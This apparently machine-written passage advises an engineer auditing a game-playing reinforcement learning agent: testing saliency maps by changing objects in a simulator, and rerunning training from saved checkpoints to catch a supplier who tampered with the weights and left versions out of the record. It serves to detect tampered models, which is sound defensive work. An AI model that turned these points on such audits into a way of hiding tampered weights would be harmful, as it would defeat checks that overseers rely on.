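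If a simulator is available, the engineer should change one object at a time before doing any more work on the maps. The engineer should start with the objects the map highlights, then try those a competent player would need, such as the ball, even if the map doesn't highlight them. If the agent responds to the ball and ignores the highlighted background, the map is wrong, and distillation may produce an agent with a more accurate map. If the agent ignores the ball, the engineer should reject the agent or retrain it with opponents that don't track the ball so closely.

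With the full training record, the engineer should compute maps for the saved versions and rerun training over the interval in which the maps change most abruptly. The engineer should also rerun the final interval, even if the saved maps look steady. A supplier can leave the tampered versions out of the record, but then training from the last saved version will not reproduce the released weights.
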